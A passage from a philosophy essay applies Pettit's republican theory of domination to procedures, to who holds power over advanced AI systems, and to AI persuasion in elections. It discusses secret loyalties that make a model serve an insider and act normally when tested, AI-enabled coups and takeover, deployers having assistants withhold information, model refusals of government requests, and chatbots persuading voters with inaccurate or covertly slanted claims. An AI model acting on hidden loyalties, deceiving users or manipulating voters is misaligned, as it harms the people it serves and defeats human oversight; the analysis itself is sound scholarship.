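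A state that treats everyone alike may still be free to choose whatever uniform laws it wants, which Pettit calls discretionary power. Citizens limit this power by choosing who governs and by contesting government actions in the courts, the media and the streets.

Since all these remedies are procedures or depend on them, an outsider who controls the procedure can undo the remedy. If the outsider can override the courts at will, officials can again single people out if he lets them. If he can change election results, he gains a share of the state's discretionary power, because only governments he can tolerate will stay in office. The officials may be honest and unaware that they owe him anything. Since their laws apply to everyone, he has power over the people who voted for them as well as the people who didn't.

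In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba explains why Pettit requires more than influence. In Pettit's 2012 account, citizens control their government only if they can influence it and use that influence to push it in a direction they want. Each citizen also needs an equal share in this control, or an alien will imposes the laws on them. By this standard, an outsider could take away citizens' control over the government's direction while leaving them equal votes and some real influence over the result.

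### Can a loser put the result down to bad luck?

Pettit uses the tough-luck test to ask whether popular control protects each citizen as well as the people as a whole. A decision to build a prison near my house can pass the test even if the officials behind it were hostile to me, as long as their hostility did not affect the result. It can pass whether or not I believe that I was merely unlucky, since I may be wrong about that, and I can keep campaigning against the prison.

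If an outsider could have reversed the decision and didn't, it seems to me that the decision still passes Pettit's test but the system does not. The prison would be going up in the same place if the outsider had never existed, so as far as the decision goes, I have just been unlucky. But Pettit offers the test for systems, and it requires citizens to share equally in an adequate system of control. Here the prison is going up because the vote went against me and because the outsider was content to leave it there. The people across town, who won the vote, have a similar problem, because they have escaped the prison only with the outsider's permission. As the Crown's critics put it in the seventeenth century, they hold their victory of grace and not of right.

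It also matters whether losers can find out if someone changed the result. The Dutch law required the government to publish any decision to set a judgment aside, so Van de Hurk could be sure that the tribunal and not the minister had decided against him. If an outsider could change a result without leaving a trace, losers could not tell an honest result from an altered one, and they would lack good reason to blame their luck even if nobody had changed it.

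### Equal influence

Kolodny would describe the wrong differently. His principle of equal influence requires that everyone subject to a decision have as much opportunity as anyone else for informed and autonomous influence over it. If somebody has more, the others can complain that the decision places them beneath that person. In voting, he counts two people's influence as equal if their votes would be equally likely to be decisive, assuming every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely. A vote is decisive if the opposite vote would have changed the result.

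Kolodny accepts that the assumption is "utterly artificial and unrealistic", and that this makes the requirement easy to meet. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. On the formal measure, every voter has the same power. The black voters obviously have a complaint, but it can't be that their individual votes have less power.

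Someone who sets the conditions of a vote can also decide its result without disturbing this equality. Ingham and Kolodny mention a boss who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so nobody does. All the workers' votes have the same weight, and the boss, who has no vote, gets the result he wants. Dzoba takes an example from the political scientist Jonathan Still, in which whoever draws a city's district boundaries could have reversed the results of two rival groups without changing anyone's vote. The city elects one councillor from each of five districts of 20,000 voters, and each group has 36,000 supporters. One group has 12,000 in each of three districts and wins three seats, enough to control the council. The other has 7,000 in each of four districts and 8,000 in the fifth, and wins none.

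The implications of equal influence are less clear for an outsider who never acts. He plainly has more opportunity for influence than anyone else, which should be enough to violate the principle. But Kolodny also writes that equal influence can rest on people's disposition to use any greater power only in ways that respect it. An outsider who has firmly resolved never to tamper with a vote might then leave everyone's influence equal. Pettit objects that such conditions may be only moral ideals that the powerful choose to follow. The objection seems fair, because the voters would be relying on the outsider's good character, just as the slave relies on her master's.

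*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) offers another objection to the outsider. Lazar doesn't accept the republican definition of freedom. He thinks eliminating every possibility of interference is neither possible nor desirable, and that "non-domination" lumps together several separate concerns. One of them is collective self-determination. Lazar argues that if one person has power over three others, then presumptively the four are not governing themselves. He is thinking of the systems that connect people online, which one executive can change for billions of users at once. On this view, the outsider wrongs the electorate as a group, and the objection doesn't require showing that each voter has become less free.

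### Five members and an outsider

A small example lets us compare an outsider's power with a voter's. A committee of five decides by majority vote whether to build the prison near my house. Each member votes yes or no, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of votes. Following Kolodny's definition, I treat them all as equally likely.

| Yes votes | Number of patterns | Votes an outsider must flip to change the result |
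|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |

A member is decisive when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote, or 37.5%. The figure is the same for all five members, so they have equal influence in Kolodny's formal sense.

In a majority vote among five people, an outsider who can see the votes and flip any one of them can change the result whenever it is three to two, which happens in 20 of the 32 possible voting patterns, or 62.5%. If he can flip two votes, he can change the result in 30 patterns, or about 94%, which is all except the two unanimous ones. If he can flip three, he can always change the result.

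Much of this advantage comes from being able to choose which vote to flip. If the outsider could flip only one particular member's vote, he could change the result in 37.5% of cases, exactly as often as that member could. Seeing all the votes and picking one that matters adds the other 25 percentage points. An outsider who is well informed but can change very few votes can therefore be more powerful than any member.

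The numbers are different if we measure how often someone gets what they want. A member who wants the prison and votes for it gets it in 11 of the 16 patterns of the other votes (about 69%). An outsider who wants it gets it in 26 of the 32 patterns of all five votes (about 81%) if they can flip one vote, and in 31 (about 97%) if they can flip two.

### Likelihood, detection and penalties

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the assumption that all patterns of votes are equally likely against American and European election data, and rejected it. If the assumption were true, having a hundred times as many voters would reduce each one's chance of being decisive to about a tenth of what it was. The data suggest that it falls to about a hundredth, because large elections are close less often than the assumption implies.

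The same correction applies to outsiders. Suppose each committee member independently has a 90% chance of voting yes. A member is then decisive about 5% of the time, and an outsider who can flip one vote can change the result about 8% of the time. An outsider who can flip two votes can still change it 41% of the time, and one who can flip three can still always change it. Lopsided opinion therefore protects well against someone who can alter only a few votes, but not against someone who can alter a majority of them.

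The likelihood of being decisive also differs from the likelihood of winning, so a voter who often loses may still have power. In another example from Ingham and Kolodny, one voter out of five belongs to a social minority. Usually the other four all vote against her, but with some probability p, which is less than a half, two of them take her side and she wins by three to two. Although she usually loses, she is decisive with probability p, while the two voters who never side with her are never decisive. If an outsider can flip two votes in the same committee, he can change every result, whether it is four to one or three to two. The minority voter's usual defeats may be bad luck as far as the other members are concerned, but even her victories depend on the outsider not intervening.

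It isn't obvious how republicans should treat these likelihoods. When we apply the robustness test, we vary what the outsider wants but hold everybody else's votes fixed. Someone who can alter a thousand votes therefore has power over a close election but not over a landslide. Nobody knows before the votes are in whether an election will be close, so I think it is best to say that he dominates the voters to some degree, and that the degree is greater if elections are often close.

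The count also assumes that an outsider can flip votes undetected. If a recount would discover and reverse nine alterations in ten, an outsider with one flip could make a lasting change in only about 6% of cases, rather than 62.5%. The threat of prison may also deter the outsider, but if it fails, the altered result still binds the losers. On the probability view, a recount and a penalty are both ways of making interference less likely. For a republican, a reliable recount is better in one respect, because it protects the result however much the outsider wants to change it, whereas a penalty protects the result only if it outweighs whatever he hopes to gain. Ben's spiteful owner shows that some people will interfere anyway.

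### If nobody touches the result

Many people will object that if the members voted freely, the clerk counted correctly and the outsider did nothing, the procedure was fair, whatever the outsider could have done. Judges Foighel and Mifsud Bonnici make this argument in their dissents in *Case of Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994). Both concluded that the farmer was not a victim of anything. The minister's power had never harmed anyone, and the Netherlands had abolished it by the time of the ruling. Mifsud Bonnici added that the minister could not have used it in this case, since there was no point in blocking a judgment that the farmer had lost.

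The last point is the hardest for a republican, but it rests only on how the case ended. When the farmer lodged his appeal, he could lose without the minister doing anything, but he could win only if the minister let him keep what he had won. Winning was therefore never fully open to him, and the fact that he lost doesn't change this, any more than a prisoner becomes free by preferring to stay in his cell.

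The dissenters are right about a good deal, all the same. The Court itself found unanimously that the hearing had been fair in other respects. It also refused the farmer the 1,020,089 guilders that he claimed for lost business and milk quota, because it was far from clear that he would have won before a proper tribunal. Even the Court's president, Rolv Ryssdal, who voted with the majority, did so reluctantly and did not think that the mere existence of the power had harmed the farmer. An unused power over a procedure is no evidence that a particular result was wrong, and it gives losers no claim to the result they wanted. (Where nothing except the procedure makes a result fair, as in Rawls's example of the bets, the objection may be stronger still, because the procedure did take place.)

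The losers can claim that somebody should take the power away. Pettit notes that a complaint about domination need not accuse anyone of doing wrong, and may be directed simply at whoever could put things right. The Dutch minister had behaved well by leaving the power unused. The farmer's complaint was against the legislature, which could have repealed the law at any time in the previous thirty-five years.

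## Who holds power through an advanced AI system, and how they could use it

The Dutch minister's power was easy to identify because a published law gave it to the government and described what the government could do with it. Power over an AI system is harder to identify because several parties share it, and much of what they can do depends on engineering and contracts that outsiders rarely see.

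Suppose Ben asks an AI assistant whether the owner of his market may turn him away, then has it draft his complaint. The company that trained the model could have changed the answer he gets. So could one of its employees, the company that offers the assistant, the company whose computers run it, or a government that can give any of them orders. The assistant itself may also have this power. These holders differ in what they could change, whether Ben would notice, and whether anyone could stop them.

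### Developers and insiders

A developer has the most power during training. It could reward answers that play down traders' rights, and the model would then tend to give Ben such answers whichever company he got it from. Developers already use this power openly, often for purposes that most people would approve of. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has stopped them from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains them to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, as Judge Gregory Katsas explains in the federal appeals court ruling *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

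Users soon notice a refusal. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem after learning of it. A slanted answer is much harder to notice. Ben sees only one answer, and he asked because he didn't already know what it should be. Someone who asked the model thousands of similar questions might detect a pattern, but a single trader probably couldn't.

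The developer can change how it trains a model without its users' agreement, although competitors, laws and its own staff restrain it somewhat. It loses much of its power over any copy that somebody else runs on their own machines, because it can no longer alter or withdraw that copy. But it keeps whatever influence it built in beforehand, and most users will eventually want the next version.

An insider is an employee, or a small group of employees, who can use the developer's power without its permission. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most worrying case, which they call a secret loyalty, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone senior trains a model to serve their own interests and to behave normally whenever anyone tests it. If this worked, neither the users nor the rest of the company would notice. On Pettit's account, the insider would then dominate people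 through the hidden loyalty, but the company would not, because it wouldn't know about it. Rules that bind the company may therefore do nothing about the insider unless they also make it hard for one employee to act alone.

### Deployers and computing hosts

A deployer can rewrite the standing instructions in minutes and give the model different instructions for different customers. If the owner of Ben's market ran the assistant, she could tell it not to mention compensation. Ben would get polite, accurate advice about getting his pitch back and might never learn what she had left out. But the model might refuse to mislead him because of how the developer trained it, and the developer could cut her off for breaking its terms. A deployer that relies on someone else's model therefore has power over its customers but is also subject to the developer's.

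Deployers can refuse service. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, mentions Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI blocked Miller's access to end the campaign. Hamilton grants that this decision may seem reasonable, but objects that it was left to a company because legislation had not kept up. Miller almost certainly noticed that he had been blocked. If a deployer instead moved an unpopular customer to a cheaper and weaker model, the customer would get slightly worse answers and might blame the technology.

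The computing host owns the data centres where the model runs. It could cut off the service, which users would notice almost at once, or slow it down, which they would probably blame on heavy demand. With enough access to the machines, it might also copy the weights or alter the messages between the model and its users, though encryption can make this difficult. Contracts forbid most of these things, but they often give the customer only compensation, months later, which does little to help someone who needed the service on a particular day. The threat is weaker when a developer can move to another host quickly.

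### A state that can switch a model off

A state can acquire much of this power by giving orders to the other holders. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. By midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Anthropic had disabled both models for every user. Presumably it had no quick way of telling which users were foreign. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter was secret, came without warning and in effect withdrew a technology worldwide.

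Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific national security reason. The concern was apparently a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that some officials thought a jailbreak could let attackers use Fable 5's hacking abilities. It also cites the Wall Street Journal's report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials about the flaw. Amazon is one of the companies whose data centres run Claude, so a company that hosts a model may have influence over its developer through access to government as well as through its machines. Passing on a warning isn't interference, though, and the officials decided how to respond.

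*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes how Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Everyone who used them had noticed the withdrawal but could not reverse it. A user in Lisbon, for example, had no vote or hearing in the country that switched the models off.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could use this power at will. Export law limits what the department may do, and a company can go to court. But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a separate dispute, calls the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and clashes of personality. An executive order that President Trump issued the same month set up a framework for the government to review advanced models before their release. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that this order rests on broad executive discretion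 and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. In October the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the framework.

The procedural account of control requires power to be exercised under effective rules that everyone concerned knows, and an unpublished framework doesn't meet that requirement. On Pettit's democratic account, American voters have some control over the officials, but foreign users have none. Both objections are compatible with governments having the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should have this power where outside assessment found unacceptable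 risks, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A state with those safeguards could still have withdrawn Fable 5, but it would have had to justify the decision to somebody.

### When a ruler no longer needs helpers

Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom may refuse orders, stall or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on power. If AI systems loyal to a leader can do the work of soldiers and officials, the leader can carry out a coup without persuading many people to take part. A leader could obtain such systems openly, by replacing staff with AI that follows their orders, or secretly, through AI with hidden loyalties. A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping to itself the strongest models for weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

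An illegal order that needs many helpers can be much more likely to fail than one that needs few. Suppose an order needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The order goes through with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If machines do most of the work and the order needs only ten people, it goes through about 60% of the time. If it needs nobody, whether it goes through depends only on whether the machines obey.

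Running more copies of a model wouldn't bring the protection back. The copies share the same weights, so they will tend to obey or refuse an order together, whereas a thousand officials could each decide separately.

The 0.6% figure overstates how likely people are to refuse, because soldiers don't decide independently, and frightened people have often carried out terrible orders together. The argument also depends on AI that can do nearly all of the work, since anyone still needed to make the arrest or load the weapon can refuse.

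Even so, the argument fits republican theory closely. Pettit counts interference towards domination only if the holder of power could carry it out without much difficulty or danger. If a president would need thousands of people to help imprison opponents, and many would refuse, that helps keep the opponents free. Once machines can do the work, citizens would lose this check, which no constitution mentions, and the president may come to dominate the opponents without giving an order and without any change in the law.

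### The Anthropic case

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic fought over whether the company should be able to refuse certain uses of its AI model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible.

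On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The formal designation followed on 3 March and rested on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

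#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the first case in August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a proper chance to respond, and had misused the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreements about contract terms.

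Her findings also describe how little power a developer may have once it has delivered a model. It was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the Claude models on the Department's systems, or see what people asked them. The restrictions on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Department used the models. The models did not change by themselves. To change one, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, and the Department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it.

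The government first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. It later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. Anthropic differed from them only in its criticism and its stubbornness over terms.

#### The appeal court in Washington

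The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in September, by two votes to one, under the other statute. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, emphasised that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute about the use of Claude in a military operation had also left the Department unsure whether the model would work as needed.

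The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's argument that a supply chain risk requires bad intent. It reasoned that "manipulate" could mean simply to control something skilfully, and "deny" could mean to decline to allow it, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes and criticizes this part of the ruling. CCIA is a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, so its criticism is partisan, but it quotes both sides. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department considers unreasonable becomes a certain danger, however openly it does so.

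The majority also rejected the free speech claim that had succeeded in California. The judges noted that the Department had kept giving Anthropic work during its years of campaigning for AI safety, and had acted only when the negotiations failed (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

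#### Is this republican reasoning?

The majority's reasoning resembles Pettit's in one respect. The majority did not ask whether Anthropic was well-meaning, just as Pettit does not ask whether the master is kind. Even if Anthropic had the best possible reasons for its restrictions, the Department would still depend on its judgement. Hegseth made a similar point more crudely when he protested that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces.

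But the statute is about risk, which depends on likelihood. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Unpredictability may be a good reason not to rely on a model in war, but it gives little support to the claim that Anthropic dominates the Department, because a company can't use a model at will if it can't predict what the model will do.

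The Department was also an unusual victim, because it is not a person and has no basic liberties. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so Anthropic's contractual terms look more like an offer the Department could turn down than the removal of one of its options. Restrictions trained into the model are closer to interference if users discover them halfway through an urgent task, but the Department tested each model before using it and could have looked for them.

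A republican would also consider the power the ruling gave the Department. It can now exclude a supplier for openly insisting on limits, without having to show that the supplier had hostile intent, and judges will defer to its view of national security. Its informal power is even less constrained. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin observed that the Department could enforce Hegseth's order anyway, by quietly declining to give future contracts to companies that disobeyed. A company that depends on military work would have good reason to comply without knowing whether the Department would do this.

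If someone has to decide how an army uses AI, a minister answerable to an elected government has a better claim than a supplier. Voters elected the president who appointed Hegseth, and Congress can change the law or remove either man from office, whereas nobody elected Amodei. But ordinary Americans had the most at stake in the surveillance dispute, and neither side's victory would have given them control. If Anthropic won, their protection would depend on the company continuing to insist on its terms. If the government won, it would depend on officials using Claude only for lawful surveillance and on the law being strict enough. Legislation enforced by courts would protect them better than either outcome.

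### Do developers dominate everyone who depends on AI?

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, makes a much broader claim than anyone made in the Anthropic litigation. People need healthcare, finance, courts and public services to exercise their basic liberties, and all of these increasingly rely on AI. If citizens can't hold these AI systems to account, they are subject to an uncontrolled power over those liberties. Maas concludes that the problem affects every citizen of a digital society, since everyone needs these services.

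Maas argues that better explanations would not solve the problem, because a dictator could explain exactly when and why he will interfere with his subjects and they would be no freer. Inviting citizens to help design a system doesn't solve it either when nobody has to listen to them. This is a good argument, and it applies to several remedies that companies like to offer. Maas wants laws that give citizens "participation teeth", meaning the means to force developers and deployers to take their views into account.

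It is less clear who is supposed to dominate whom. Maas describes a relation of power between citizens and AI systems, "including their developers and deployers". But a hospital, the company that sold it a diagnostic system and the ministry that approved the purchase have different powers, and different laws restrain them. Maas's main example is a patient who does not get needed care because of a biased system. That harm is serious, but it isn't domination in Pettit's sense if nobody chose the bias or could direct it at will. The claim that citizens have no effective recourse also needs evidence from each sector, since a patient can sometimes sue a hospital that relied on bad software.

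Hamilton's *Digital Domination* gives more concrete examples, mainly the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and in advertisements. Hamilton argues that the owners of these algorithms can influence users' behaviour and beliefs, and can affect elections abroad, without answering to the people concerned. Deleting one's account does not remove this power, Hamilton argues, because other people's use of the platforms still affects who governs. This argument is persuasive, and it applies equally to someone who never uses an AI assistant but lives among voters who do.

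Some of Hamilton's examples are weaker. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise, and Hamilton compares him to a slave flattering his master. But nobody at the advertising company knows about the ring or wants to reveal it, and Hamilton accepts that accidental interference is not an injustice. Hamilton also concedes that newspapers and television companies could dominate people in the same way. The most plausible difference with AI is that a model can talk to millions of people separately, so that none of them sees what the others were told.

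Hamilton also grants that recent research has allayed some fears about social media algorithms, but replies that their potential to influence society is enough. A republican can agree, but someone still has to show that this potential exists and how large it is. If a company could not change many minds however hard it tried, its unused power to do so is small, so experiments on persuasion matter to the argument.

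### Could an AI system dominate people itself?

Like Maas, Hamilton often describes the algorithm itself as dominating people. On Pettit's theory, this makes sense only if the algorithm is an agent with a will. Hamilton discusses an essay by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will and so can't dominate anyone. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination, because it would leave less to officials' discretion. For that to happen, citizens must be able to contest the decisions, and the system must not just carry out its creators' wishes.

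This seems right about a program that scores loan applications, but less convincing about systems that plan, use tools and work towards a goal for hours without supervision. Pettit already treats companies and states as agents, although presumably neither has feelings of its own, so he can't exclude an AI system merely because it isn't conscious. The test seems to be whether it pursues aims fairly consistently and adjusts its actions to achieve them. Amodei describes Anthropic's training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A developer's description proves little, but if this one is even roughly accurate, it is hard to be sure that such a system lacks the kind of will a company has.

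An agent also needs power that others do not control. Suppose an AI system runs the bookings for Ben's market and can refuse him a pitch. If the owner can overrule or replace it whenever she likes, Ben mainly depends on her, though the system could do some damage before she stepped in. If neither she nor the developer nor a court could correct it in time, Ben would depend on the system itself.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales considers the extreme case and asks what it would mean for AI systems to gain power and for humans to lose it. Bales treats these as separate matters and asks what else would have to be true for one to lead to the other. Republicans can add that domination could begin well before a takeover. People might keep their jobs, votes and property, and do much as they pleased, while an AI system that nobody could overrule was able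 to take any of these away. They would be dominated even if the system acted only for their good.

An AI system can behave differently in a situation that its training never covered, even if nobody has changed its weights, and the people who depend on it may have no way of finding out in advance. This weakens the reply that a defender of the probability view would make, that an AI system might be far more dependable than any master because its weights stay the same unless someone changes them. The system would resemble Kramer's giant if it were certain never to harm anyone, but fixed weights don't provide that certainty.

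A model that will not help its developer, its deployer or the state break the law restrains all three, so some hope AI systems could take over from the soldiers and clerks who used to refuse illegal orders. But if none of the three can correct the model, even by a lawful and public procedure, then the model itself holds unchecked power.

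## Elections: the power to shift votes

If a company that runs an AI assistant has power over elections, that power comes from influencing what voters believe or whether they turn out. Unlike the outsider in the committee example, the company cannot flip votes after people have cast them. The extent of its power depends on whether it could change a result, whether anyone would notice, and what it would risk by trying. Researchers first measured this kind of influence at large scale on social media, years before voters had AI assistants.

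### The Facebook message of 2010

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of about 60 million users' news feeds. It included a link for finding a polling place, a button marked "I Voted", and the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. Of two other randomly chosen groups of about 600,000 users each, one saw the same reminder without the faces and the other saw no reminder. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no reminder. The reminder without faces made no measurable difference.

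The close friends of people who saw the faces also voted more. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, or 340,000 in all. The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* gives 60,000 direct votes and "an additional 340,000", which readers could take to mean 400,000. Even the correct total is rough, because the margin of error on the direct effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, found a direct effect of 0.24 points and estimated that the message added 270,000 votes.

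Facebook chose the groups at random, so it wasn't trying to help either party. In his 2014 New Republic essay, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined Mark Zuckerberg favoring one candidate, working out users' politics from the pages they had "liked", and showing the reminder only to people who would probably vote his way. Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering. He thought the main thing stopping Facebook from doing it was the fear that angry users would leave. But everyone's news feed is different, so users have no standard version to compare theirs with, and the people with most cause to complain wouldn't know the reminder existed.

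This case is difficult for Pettit's definition of interference because the reminder is truthful and doesn't remove or replace anyone's options. Facebook would not be interfering with the people who saw it, and probably not with the people who didn't. A republican who objects to the reminder has to object to Facebook's power over the election result, which binds everyone in the country, including people who have never used Facebook.

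### What a persuasive conversation can do

Unlike a reminder, which can only affect whether people vote, a chatbot can also argue with them about whom to vote for. Two large studies from December 2025 measured how persuasive these arguments are.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued politely for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The model was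 most persuasive with people who had opposed its candidate, and more persuasive when it discussed policies than when it discussed personality. In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied policy issues instead of candidates. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, for an average of nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

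Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Packing the conversation with factual claims helped much more, as did having a second model pick the most persuasive of a dozen draft replies. The second method raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from the previous year. A persuader therefore doesn't need an especially powerful model. A large AI company's advantage over someone who downloads a small model is its audience.

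Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, 81% of claims were broadly accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to the facts, and most of what the models wrote was accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

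Accuracy matters to a republican because honest argument isn't interference. A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate and tells the truth leaves voters free to judge for themselves, even if it changes many minds, but one that relies on false claims, or pretends to be neutral while arguing for one side, misrepresents their options. Kolodny could object even to the honest chatbot, because its owner would have far more opportunity to influence the election than any voter has.

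The owner would also have a more persuasive advocate than anyone could previously hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position being defended, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The models' advantage over the debaters disappeared when they had to write as briefly and slowly as people do.

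### Why a point on a scale is not a vote

An average shift on a preference scale doesn't show how many votes a chatbot would win. If a hundred Trump supporters each move three points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, the average moves by three points and perhaps nobody's vote changes. If three of them move from 0 to 100 and the rest don't move, the average shifts by the same amount, but three votes change.

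Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose her than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model, and the equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. Compared with people's own answers before the conversation, rather than with the group that talked to the opposing model, the gains were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada and Poland, the differences between the groups that talked to opposing models were larger, roughly 6 to 10 points.

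Even these figures measure stated intentions, minutes after people talked to the chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put some on their guard. But they had also agreed to take part and had no rival campaign competing for their attention, which probably helped the chatbot.

People's actions can also differ from their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions. In their two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Signing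 a petition takes less effort than voting, so these figures can't be applied directly to elections. Still, someone who wanted to influence an election might do better by getting existing supporters to vote, as in Zittrain's example, than by converting opponents.

### Slant that nobody announces

A voter who knows that a chatbot is campaigning can discount what it tells them or stop using it. A familiar assistant that seems neutral but slants its answers would be more worrying. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

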